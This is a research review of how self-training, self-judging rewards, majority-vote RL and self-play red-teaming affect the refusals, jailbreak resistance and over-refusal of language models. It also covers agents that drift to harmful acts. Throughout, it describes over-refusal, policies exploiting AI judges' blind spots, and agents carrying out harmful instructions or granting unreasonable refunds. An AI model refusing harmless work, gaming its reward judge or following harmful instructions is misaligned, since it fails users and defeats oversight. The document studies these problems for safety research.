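| Harmful | Safe | 1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Safe | Harmful | −0.5 |

The model also judged whether each reply suited the request. If a safe reply was unsuitable, its reward changed sign. Refusing a harmless request should therefore earn −0.5, unless the model misclassifies the request as harmful. The 2,000 training prompts in each round included harmless requests, plainly harmful requests and disguised harmful requests.

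| Model | Attack success, attacks used in training | Attack success, new harmful requests | Over-refusal (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% → 0% | 28% → 0% | 6% → 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% → 0% | 51% → 3% | 2% → 6% |

A GPT model scored attack success, so these gains don't depend on the trained model's own scoring. Scores on mathematics, general knowledge and ordinary instructions stayed within three points of the originals. Each model refused about ten more of XSTest's 250 safe prompts than before. Ding and colleagues regard this as a minor drawback. Fine-tuning the same models on safe answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet caused a larger increase, raising over-refusal to 12% and 17%.

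In the odds model, these increases correspond to a Δ/β of roughly 0.2 per round for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Both are below the invented value of 0.5. Each estimate comes from only two measurements, so it can't show whether the increase was speeding up or leveling off. The training also penalized distance from the original model, which would limit compounding.

The judge's standard seems to have changed along with the answers. The published breakdown implies that Llama recognized about 72% of the disguised requests as harmful before training and 100% afterward, while Qwen went from about 75% to 99%. This was an improvement, since the requests were harmful. But a model that also became more likely to classify harmless requests as harmful would start rewarding itself for refusing them. Having every version classify the same harmless prompts would show whether this happened.

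Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, rewarded the model for confidence instead of using verdicts. They measured confidence as low entropy, where entropy is the model's average uncertainty about each next word. On jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's safe refusals had an average entropy of 0.48, compared with 1.16 for its harmful answers. The researchers attribute the difference to earlier safety training, which repeated a small set of refusals many times.

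They then trained four models to prefer their lower-entropy replies, using 15,000 unlabeled prompts. Averaged over 20 jailbreak methods, the share of attempts that Llama-3.1-8B resisted rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. With random rewards it was 85.2%, and with the reward reversed, so that uncertain replies scored higher, it fell to 72.1%. A reward for low perplexity, which favors text familiar to the model, raised it to 98.7%. These controls directly support the earlier inference that a judge that favors familiar text would strengthen a model's habit of refusing.

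Changing the strength of the penalty had the effect that the odds formula predicts. With β at 0.0001, the model resisted 99.7% of attacks but lost 5.6 points on a reasoning test. With β at 0.01, it resisted 93.6%.

However, a model's confidence doesn't measure harm. These models resisted 83–96% of attacks from the start, and the method improved safety because they were already more confident when refusing. Shen and colleagues report that with continued training the model occasionally refused harmless questions, and they suggest stopping early or using a stronger penalty. They don't report how often this happened.

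### Majority votes with jailbreaks in the mix

A model can also reward itself using a vote among its own samples. Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model on questions without known answers. The model answers each question many times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Samples that match the label receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. This often improves performance on mathematics, where correct answers tend to match.

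In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) studied how this method affects refusals. They trained five small chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics problems. Each prompt's label came from 64 votes. Each run had 250 steps of eight prompts, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They used a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, to measure attack success on three sets of jailbreak prompts, but not to compute the reward.

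Training on mathematics alone barely affected safety. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and jailbreak set, the attack success rate changed by three percentage points or less. The largest exception was Llama-3.2-3B on WildJailbreak, where the rate fell from 35% to 5% for no obvious reason.

The researchers then mixed other prompts into the mathematics problems. In most runs, they added 60% as many jailbreak prompts as there were problems and tested the models on held-out prompts from the same set. In the remaining runs, they added 50 harmless instructions and tested the models on JailbreakV-28k.

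| Model | JailbreakV-28k added | WildJailbreak added | Llama artifacts added | Harmless instructions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% | 27% → 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% | 22% → 25% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% | 9% → 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% | 4% → 20% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% | 1% → 3% |

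When training included jailbreak prompts, attack success fell in 13 of the 15 cases, stayed the same in one and rose in one. When training used harmless instructions, attack success rose in all five models. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the models were learning to follow instructions in general, including harmful ones.

Small differences in these figures are weak evidence, because the same untrained model sometimes has different starting rates on the same jailbreak set in the mathematics-only and mixed experiments. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, began at 0% on the Llama artifacts in one and 18% in the other. The 12-point rise in Qwen2.5-1.5B is smaller than that 18-point gap, but the fall from 74% to 0% is far too large to explain this way.

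Both kinds of mixture reduced the improvement in mathematics. The team ran the mixed training for 350 steps so that it would include as many mathematics problems as before.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Mathematics only | Jailbreaks added (three sets) | Harmless instructions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7–13.3% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.0% | 37.7% | 32.3–36.0% | 33.7% |
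| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.2% | 10.8% | 1.2–6.1% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1–21.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5% | 14.0% | 0.0–9.0% | 9.5% |

Adding jailbreak prompts lowered mathematics scores by 1.5 to 14 points compared with training on mathematics alone. In eight of the nine Llama runs, the model was worse at mathematics after training than before. In the training logs, models reused the same phrases for unrelated problems. After training with WildJailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-1B often called a problem a classic and answered 0, even when that was wrong.

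These losses also make the safety results harder to interpret. A model that produces stock phrases regardless of the question will rarely write a usable answer to a harmful request, so its attack success rate falls even if it hasn't become any better at recognizing harm. The experiment has no over-refusal rate that could separate this effect from better recognition of harm. The mathematics scores show that the models were getting worse at harmless tasks, but they don't measure how often the models refused them.

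### How a minority of refusals can win

Majority-vote training made Qwen2.5-0.5B less harmful, even though the model gave harmful answers to 74% of the Llama artifact prompts beforehand. Khattar and colleagues attribute this to how the method extracts an answer from each response. For a mathematics problem, it takes the final result. A refusal has no such result, so the method uses the last token, which is a word or part of a word. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, while harmful answers end in many, so refusals can win the vote even when most responses are harmful.

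Suppose 17 of the 64 samples are refusals with the same ending, and the other 47 comply. If no ending appears in more than 16 of the compliant answers, the refusals win the vote with 27% of the samples. All 17 refusals then receive a reward of 1, and all 47 compliant answers receive 0. Training makes the refusals more common, so they win the next vote more easily. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the useful form of this effect, in which a correct answer with only 30% of the samples wins because the wrong answers are scattered.

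A win by 17 votes to 16 could also be luck. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a vote can produce a bad label. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or the answer that wins the vote may not be the one the model would give most often over many more samples.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. One experiment shows that the rewards on jailbreak prompts matter. When the researchers gave rewards only when the winning label was a number, adding JailbreakV-28k prompts to the training of Qwen2.5-0.5B no longer changed its safety or hurt its mathematics. Attackers can still design prompts that exploit the vote, get past this filter and make a model more harmful.

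In a further test, the researchers gave every reply without a number the same blank label. If shared endings fully explained the refusals' advantage, this should have removed it, because a harmful answer without a number would now match a refusal. Instead, some preliminary runs showed an even stronger shift toward safety, though not consistently across models and jailbreak sets. One possible reason is that harmful answers often contain numbered steps, which would still give them different labels from refusals. A direct test would count the labels in each vote and check whether refusals won on the prompts where the model's behavior changed.

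### Does training amplify what was already there?

Khattar and colleagues conclude that the method reinforces whatever a model does most often in response to the added prompts, so a model that mostly refuses them becomes safer and one that mostly complies becomes more harmful.

The results fit this account well in the 12 cases where attack success started below 50%. It fell in 11 of them, and in the twelfth it was already at 1%. But a general push toward refusing, or toward meaningless stock phrases, would produce the same pattern. The more informative cases are the three in which the model initially gave harmful answers to most prompts. Only one of these clearly fits the account, with attack success rising from 82% to 94%. In the other two, it barely moved from 90% to 88% and fell from 74% to 0%.

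The claim works better if "behavior" means the most common label instead of the most common kind of reply. The convergence proof also suggests this reading, since sharpening favors the single most likely answer, not the largest category. In the invented example with 90 compliant answers, the refusal began at 10% and still took over. On this reading, a safety test before training can't predict the direction of drift, because an attack success rate counts all harmful answers together and doesn't show how much they vary. However, the proof uses the probability of a whole answer, while the vote compares only the extracted labels.

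Even the most common label doesn't always win. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied majority-vote training on multiple-choice questions, where each question eventually settles on one answer. If two answers start close together, random variation in the first few votes can put the runner-up ahead, and the reward then widens its lead. In the simplest version of their theory, in which training on one answer doesn't directly affect the others, the chance of this is

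P(runner-up wins) = P(Z > gap / (σ√η))

where Z is a standard normal variable, the gap is the initial difference in log-probability between the two answers, η is the size of each training step and σ measures the noise in the votes. Smaller steps average over more votes and make an upset less likely. In one simulated question with ten options and two close leaders, the runner-up won 30% of the time. Once an answer reached a probability of 95%, the outcome was effectively final. Among 1,792 such questions that the team kept training, none changed its answer later.

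The same may happen with borderline requests, where an early streak of votes determines whether the model ends up refusing or complying. Two training runs with different random seeds could end up with opposite behavior, so a single result, such as the rise from 82% to 94%, is hard to interpret.

In a real network, training on one answer also changes the probabilities of related answers. Hwang and colleagues found that this can determine which answer wins. As the trailing answers lose votes and become less likely, they also lower the probability of whichever leading answer is more closely connected to them. When the team included these connections, they could predict before training began which answer the model would settle on for a question, and they did so better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes.

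Their experiments covered only single-letter answers, but the mechanism suggests another way refusals could become the most common response. Harmful answers to the same request probably have more in common with each other than with a refusal. When training makes a less common harmful answer less likely, it might also make the most common one less likely, so that a slightly less common refusal could overtake it. Similar spillover between prompts might explain why rewarding answers to harmless instructions made all five models more willing to answer harmful ones.

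## Self-play red-teaming with an outside judge

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find requests that make it misbehave. In self-play red-teaming, a model or its copies write both the attacks and the answers, and training rewards both roles over many rounds. Five recent self-play systems lowered attack success on most of the tests their developers ran. But the verdicts in all five, or the labels those verdicts were based on, came from other models, whereas in the majority-vote experiment the policy's own samples set the reward. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from self-play and how much from the judge.

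### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had one model play both sides. Their system, Self-RedTeam, starts from 26,000 plain requests, half of them harmful and half harmless. Each turn of the game works like this:

1. The model, as attacker, rewrites a request. It disguises a harmful request, or makes a harmless one look suspicious.
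2. The same model, as defender, answers the rewritten request without access to the attacker's reasoning.
3. WildGuard, a fixed safety classifier, labels the rewritten request as harmful or not, the answer as harmful or not, and the answer as a refusal or not.
4. The defender earns reward for a harmless answer, and for refusing only when the request is harmful. The attacker earns the opposite.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the shared weights using both roles' rewards.

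The attacker can win by drawing out a harmful answer or by provoking a refusal of a harmless request. It loses reward if it changes a request's original intent, which keeps the mix of harmful and harmless requests roughly balanced. The team also trained the model on ordinary answers from its starting version to preserve its conversational quality.

| Model | Attack success (WildGuardTest) | Attack success (WildJailbreak) | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts answered | XSTest safe prompts answered |
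|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.5% → 24.5% | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 87.2% → 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.3% → 17.9% | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.9% → 8.0% | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 95.6% → 96.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% → 9.4% | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 92.4% → 94.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 47.8% → 13.8% | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 98.8% → 92.0% |

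The four ordinary models became safer and also answered slightly more of XSTest's safe prompts. But every model answered fewer harmless prompts phrased like jailbreaks. Llama's refusal rate on those prompts rose from 1.6% to 6.4%. The model in the last row began as a version of Llama edited to remove its refusals. It learned to refuse again but also turned down about a fifth of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts.

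### What the game adds

Liu and colleagues also trained a defender on a fixed set of attacks, with no attacker learning alongside it. On Qwen2.5-14B, this cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 74.2% to 50.5%, while self-play cut it to 37.2%. Training on fixed attacks therefore achieved nearly two-thirds of the improvement from self-play, and about 70% of it on HarmBench's jailbreaks. On DAN, a set of role-play jailbreaks, it worked just as well as self-play. The defender trained on fixed attacks also answered slightly more of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, 98.8% compared with 96.9% for the self-play defender.

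Self-play produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a defender that never changed ended up using a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) changed the attacker and the judge separately. Its AdvGame system trains the attacker and defender as two models. A larger language model compares two answers to the same attack, and the defender learns from that preference through DPO. The table gives attack success for Qwen2.5-7B.

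| Version | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.6% | 31.6% | 36.3% |
| Full method | 8.5% | 4.7% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns the format but not how to attack better | 16.6% | 5.1% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each answer alone | 30.8% | 14.1% | 20.7% |
| Latest models write the training samples | 49.5% | 19.9% | 25.0% |

Asking the judge for separate scores instead of comparisons did more damage than stopping the attacker from improving. It also produced higher rewards during training, which Paulus and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models were exploiting the judge's errors.

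The largest loss came from changing which weights generate the training samples, a choice unrelated to the judge. The full method uses a running average of each model's recent weights, and using the latest weights instead made training less stable. If safety got worse after someone removed the outside judge from such a system, they would need to rule out this kind of instability before attributing the decline to the judge's removal.

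### Should the attacker and defender share weights?

Paulus and colleagues object to having one model play both roles. They argue that a model that writes effective attacks when asked is already unsafe as a defender. Training might also push the shared model toward refusing to write attacks, which would end the game. When they tried the standard Llama-3.1-8B as the attacker, it refused to write attacks, so they used a version with its refusals removed.

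Wen, He and colleagues (2026) add in *MAGIC* that the attacker and defender roles produce conflicting gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the weights. An update that helps the attacker write about a harmful subject may also make the defender more willing to discuss it, and the defender's next update then undoes some of the attacker's progress. MAGIC uses two models and trains one while the other stays fixed. Its Llama attacker also refused most of its attack-writing tasks at first, so the team fine-tuned it on examples of 20 ways to disguise a request, with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

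Strictly zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, have another problem. If gibberish counts as a failure for the defender, the attacker can win by sending prompts that make the defender produce it. AdvGame therefore rewards its attacker only when the defender gives a coherent reply that complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.

These objections are reasonable, but the evidence on shared weights is mixed. Liu and colleagues rescaled the rewards separately for each role and found this critical for training one model on opposing goals. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that sharing helped their system, Safety Self-Play, which also uses one model for both roles. Under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps refining a prompt, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 2.4% of the time after the full training and 6.9% after training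 without the unified model.

AdvGame and MAGIC had lower attack success rates than Self-RedTeam in their developers' tests. On WildJailbreak, the rates for Qwen2.5-7B were 8.5% with AdvGame and 41.1% with Self-RedTeam. But AdvGame also used a different judge, reward and training algorithm, so the gap can't be attributed to separate weights.

Separate weights didn't prevent over-refusal either. After AdvGame training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 69.9% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts, down from 98.8%. A variant that trained on the judge's numerical scores cut attack success on WildJailbreak to 1.5%, but that model answered only 45.6% of the harmless prompts. Paulus and colleagues suspect their Llama attacker was too weak to write many convincing harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, so the defender had little practice at answering them.

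They also trained Llama with Self-RedTeam's public code, and the resulting model answered 72.8% of these prompts, compared with the 93.6% that Liu and colleagues had reported. Both teams found that the untrained model answered more than 98%, so a generally stricter evaluator probably doesn't explain the gap. The two training runs may simply have turned out differently, as runs with different seeds did in the Jev experiment.

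### An evaluator that trains too

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, come closer to a closed loop because their judge also changes. An attacker, a defender and an evaluator all start as copies of the same Qwen3 model and take turns training. The attacker disguises 200 harmful requests from HarmBench in nine ways, and the evaluator sorts the defender's answers into three classes:

| Answer | Reward |
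|---|---|
| Unsafe | −1 |
| Bare refusal | 0 |
| Safe and helpful | +1 |

Under this reward, a refusal earns more than harmful help but less than safe guidance, such as an explanation of where to get support. Self-RedTeam, by contrast, rewards a refusal more than other safe answers to a harmful request.

The −1/0/+1 scale also determines how much risk the defender should take. If the evaluator would judge an attempt to help safely as unsafe with probability p, and as safe and helpful otherwise, the attempt's expected reward is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. Refusing earns 0, so training favors the attempt whenever p is below 50%. This discourages needless refusals but also favors attempts with a considerable chance of producing a harmful answer.

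After ten rounds, attack success against the 14-billion-parameter defender had fallen from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench, a test based on risk categories from regulations and company policies. The 14B attacker also improved, and after 16 rounds its success rate against an untrained Qwen3-8B had risen from about 22% to 68%.

This is not evidence that a model can safely supply its own standard, because the evaluator learns from labels that other models choose by vote. One group of models votes on whether an answer is safe, and another votes on whether it is useful. The evaluator's weights change from round to round, but training on these outside labels keeps moving its verdicts toward the same standard. Tan and colleagues still warn that the evaluator's errors could grow over the rounds.

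On a 3,000-example test, the 14B evaluator's accuracy rose from 97.0% to 98.2%. The 4B evaluator's accuracy rose from 48.2% to only 56.2%, yet attack success against the 4B defender trended downward, possibly because the small evaluator mostly confused refusals with helpful guidance. Such mistakes would have little effect on attack success but could seriously distort the reward for refusing. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish them from failures to detect harm.

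The main results don't include how often the defender refuses harmless prompts. Tan and colleagues tested reasoning, coding and instruction following, and the 14B defender scored within a point of the original model. But a model can remain as good at mathematics and still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process. The defender's training included only disguised harmful requests, so it wasn't trained to distinguish them from harmless ones.

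### Rewards against blanket refusal

MAGIC's developers worried that the defender would learn to refuse everything. Their judge, Qwen3Guard, gives one reward for a safe answer, and a separate refusal reward depends on the original request. The defender gains if it refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one, and loses in the two opposite cases. Suppose each reward is worth 1 point and half of the requests are harmful. The average rewards are:

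| Defender | Safety reward only | Refusal reward added |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 1 | 1 |
| Answers everything, including harmful requests in full | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses only harmful requests | 1 | 2 |

With the safety reward alone, refusing every request scores as high as ideal behavior. Adding the refusal reward makes ideal behavior score higher, but only if training includes harmless requests. If every request is harmful, refusing everything still earns the full 2 points.

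These rewards still favor caution on ambiguous requests. Suppose a request has a probability q of being harmful. Refusing earns 2q on average, and answering in full earns 2 − 4q, so the defender does better by refusing once q exceeds one in three. With equal weights, the defender therefore maximizes its reward by refusing some harmless requests that look suspicious. Self-RedTeam's rewards have the same structure, which might explain why its models became slightly less willing to answer harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

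Wen and colleagues tested several versions of MAGIC on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | Attack success (WildJailbreak) | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts answered | XSTest safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| No attacker, plain harmful prompts only | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Attacker present but frozen | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

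The game made the model less likely to over-refuse, but the full method was less safe on WildJailbreak than the two simpler versions. The version trained without an attacker answered nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts but refused half of the harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, so a single over-refusal test isn't enough. Qwen3Guard supplied the training reward and also judged most of these tests, which may make all the trained versions look better than they are.

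The Safety Self-Play system has no such protection. It trains on 5,000 harmful goals and no harmless requests. An outside language model scores each answer from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance), and the rewards are:

defender's reward = (5 − score) / 4

attacker's reward = (score − 1) / 4

A defender that always refuses therefore earns the maximum reward. The system also stores failed attacks and defenses and replays them, prioritizing the cases the model handles worst or has practiced least. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 80.4% to 2.4%. The trained model refused 25.3% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, fewer than any of the four rival defenses. But Wang and colleagues give no refusal rate for the untrained model, so we can't tell from this figure whether self-play raised or lowered over-refusal.

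Kim and Kumar tried to reduce over-refusal by giving their model, SEAR, two opposing goals within a single answer. On harmful prompts, SEAR earns one reward for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning, up to a cap, and another for a safe final answer. They argue that models over-refuse because of a failure to think through what an ambiguous request might mean, and that a model that has explored the harmful reading can better tell when it doesn't apply.

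A first version applied the sum of both rewards to the whole response. The reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Critics of shared weights describe this kind of interference. Applying each reward only to its own part of the response fixed the problem without separate models.

SEAR scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and compliance, compared with 0.892 for a model trained only on a reward for the final answer. The measure is the quadratic mean, √((safety² + compliance²) / 2), which slightly favors lopsided results. A model with 100% safety and 80% compliance gets 0.906, while one with 90% on each gets 0.900, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean less over-refusal. SEAR also depended on an outside judge, a moderation classifier that scored both its answers to harmful prompts and its reasoning.

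### Checking the judge before using it

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the defender's answers are safe against any prompt. The argument is short:

1. Assume that the judge gives every refusal a score of zero, harmful answers negative scores and good answers positive ones.
2. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium can't be below zero.
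3. If some prompt still gave the defender a negative score, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, so the game wouldn't be at equilibrium.

"Safe" in this theorem means only that the judge's score is not negative. If the judge scores fake news as harmless, a defender that writes fake news on request meets the guarantee. The training reward used in practice adds other terms, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach.

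A judge's blind spots are a particular problem in self-play because the attacker gets no reward for harm that the judge misses. Suppose the defender apologizes and then gives full instructions, and the judge scores the response as a refusal because of the apology, a bias many AI judges have. The defender wins that turn, and the attacker learns to try something else. More rounds would then make the defender better at resisting only the attacks that the judge recognizes, because the attacker would stop trying the others.

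Liu and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that their gains aren't specific to WildGuard:

- **Another training judge.** Training Qwen2.5-7B on Qwen3Guard's verdicts instead lowered attack success on WildJailbreak further, from 48.9% to 44.1%, with WildGuard as the evaluator.
- **Other evaluators.** Separate judges scored the attacks that adapt to the model, and success under PAIR fell from 30.5% to 18.5%.
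- **Labeled prompts.** Several benchmarks come with labels for which requests are harmful, so a classifier doesn't have to decide this.

Together these make it unlikely that the model just learned to exploit WildGuard's quirks, but they do less to rule out mistakes that several judges share. Lee and colleagues found that the commercial judge Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers in a human-labeled set. WildGuard missed 16 of the same 30, and Llama Guard 3 missed 15. If Jev's and Llama Guard's errors were independent, Llama Guard would have missed only about three. Replacing one classifier with another may therefore leave many of the same errors undetected.

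Lee and colleagues propose four checks for any judge that will supply a reward:

1. Before training, fix the judge's question and the confidence level above which its verdicts count as reliable.
2. Compare its verdicts with human labels to learn which errors it makes. Jev's confident errors on the labeled set were all missed harm, with no false alarms.
3. During training, have two other judges look for harm that the reward judge confidently passes.
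4. Have people label a sample of the answers from late in training.

The third check needs to measure both the amount of missed harm and its share of all remaining harm. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 100 are harmful and the judge misses 10 of them. After training, 20 are harmful and the judge misses 6. The share missed has risen from 10% to 30%, but the amount has fallen from 10 to 6, so the policy isn't producing more harm that the judge misses. In the 11 runs that used Jev's probabilities as the reward, the share rose in most runs. The amount fell in all 11, though the fall was statistically clear in only seven.

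Stronger judges didn't solve the problem. People labeled as harmful ten of the answers that Jev had confidently passed, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of the ten. But the annotators disagreed, so many of these answers may be borderline.

The checks focus on missed harm, and Lee and colleagues list over-refusal on borderline prompts as an open problem. Adding a second judge made over-refusal worse in one of their designs, where GPT-4o-mini judged answers to harmful prompts when Jev's verdict was uncertain. In an audited sample of these uncertain cases, GPT-4o-mini labeled 58.1% of the harmless answers as harmful. Llama models trained this way refused 49.7% and 39.3% of the difficult harmless prompts in two runs, compared with 25.6% and 15.7% without the second judge, and attack success didn't clearly improve.

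### Removing the outside judge

None of these studies removes the outside judge while keeping the rest of the system the same. Paulus and colleagues came closest with AdvGame, when they replaced their 32-billion-parameter judge with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from which the policy started. Training rewards rose, and they suspect that the policy was exploiting the weaker judge. But the smaller judge may also give higher scores to the same responses. The swap changed the judge's size as well as its relation to the policy, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

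Comparing separate studies can't show whether self-judging would still work in self-play. Ding and colleagues' model judged its own answers for three rounds, without an outside judge, and reached very low attack success. But it trained on a fixed set of prompts, with no attacker learning against it.

A direct test would run the same game separately with each of three judges: an outside classifier, a frozen copy of the starting policy, and the current policy. If the frozen copy did as well as the classifier, the starting model could already judge well enough to train itself. If only the runs judged by the current policy drifted, the cause would be the change in the judge's standard during training. The prompts, attacker and training settings would have to stay the same, and each judge would need several runs.

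Researchers would also have to decide whether to keep the labels on the starting requests. Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC all begin with requests already labeled harmful or harmless, and their rewards use those labels. A system that kept the labels would still have an outside standard for when to refuse, even if the policy judged every answer itself.

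## Refusals after self-training on other skills

Many self-training systems aim only at skills such as coding or mathematics, and their rewards don't score refusals. Safety tests of these systems provide a comparison for models trained on their own refusal scores. If a model refuses less after teaching itself to code, a similar drop in a model that scores its own refusals might come mostly from training in general rather than from those scores.

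### Coding, planning and computer use

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran safety tests on three such systems before and after self-training:

- **Absolute-Zero** has one model invent coding problems and then solve them. A program runs the code to check the answers, and the model earns reward for correct solutions and for problems of a useful difficulty.
- **AgentGen** generates simulated environments and planning tasks, then trains a model on attempts at those tasks.
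- **SEAgent** practices operating a computer, on tasks that get harder as it improves.

Absolute-Zero was tested the most thoroughly. The table shows the share of safe answers on three sets of harmful prompts and the share of refusals on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code.

| Starting model | HarmBench, safe | HEx-PHI, safe | SALAD-Bench, safe | RedCode-Gen, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
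| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

The share of safe answers fell in all 12 comparisons, by 2.7 to 11.6 percentage points. The smallest fall was eight of HEx-PHI's 300 prompts and could be chance. But SALAD-Bench has about 21,300 prompts, so each fall there involves more than a thousand answers.

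An answer can count as safe without being a refusal. HarmBench and SALAD-Bench each supply a classifier that labels answers safe or unsafe. On HEx-PHI, GPT-4.1 scored answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for full compliance, counted as unsafe. A weak model can therefore pass these tests by trying to help with a harmful request and failing. Absolute-Zero made the models better at reasoning, so part of the decline in safety scores may come from models succeeding at harmful requests they previously tried to help with and failed.

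The RedCode-Gen results are less open to this objection because GPT-4o, the judge, counted only clear refusals. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B refused 50 of the 160 requests before self-training and one afterward. But even irrelevant code counted as a failure to refuse, so these figures don't measure how much working malware the model wrote.

Shao and colleagues also retrained two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten steps. The share of safe answers declined gradually over the run.

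SEAgent was tested on 140 tasks from RiOSWorld, a safety test for agents that use a computer. Judged by fixed rules, it completed an unsafe action in 39.5% of tasks before self-training and 55.3% afterward. Greater skill may explain part of this rise, since the trained agent also completed 40.5% of ordinary tasks in a code editor, up from 13.0%. But the trained agent also carried out harmful or biased instructions that the original had explicitly refused. In a published example, it began inserting a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers.

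AgentGen's model, which began as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, also became less safe on a test of 2,000 agent tasks. None of the three systems was tested on harmless requests, so over-refusal may have fallen along with refusals of harmful requests.

### An agent that changed only its memory

An agent can also improve without any change to its weights. SE-Agent, a coding agent unrelated to SEAgent, writes down lessons from past tasks and adds them to its prompt. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B on 50 software problems for three rounds, and its success rate rose from 46% to 60%. They then sent the same model RedCode-Gen's requests for malicious code, with and without the lessons. The table also includes two experiments that kept the weights of Qwen2.5-72B fixed.

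| Model and change | Refusals | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, lessons added | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Same lessons, with a note that they are only for reference | 66.9% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, memory of past tasks added | 46.3% → 11.9% | 53.1% → 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, steps of its work rearranged | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

With the lessons in its prompt, Qwen3-Coder refused 87 of the 160 requests, down from 159. Of the other 73 replies, 33 counted as successful attacks and 40 were neither refusals nor successes, so the fall in refusals overstates the rise in harm.

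This result resembles the effect of a new system prompt more than drift during training. The lessons came with an invitation to learn from earlier successes and use them to complete the current task. Without a comparison prompt of similar length on another topic, we can't tell whether the lessons or the invitation weakened the refusals. Adding a note that the memories were only for reference restored just over a quarter of the lost refusals, and the agent solved as many software problems as before.

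The change can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent's decisions stayed stable until about round 60, when it began granting unreasonable refunds. Shortly before, it had received a high rating for one such refund and stored the episode in memory. Unreasonable refunds differ from harmful answers, but testing only every few dozen rounds could miss a similarly sudden change in refusals.

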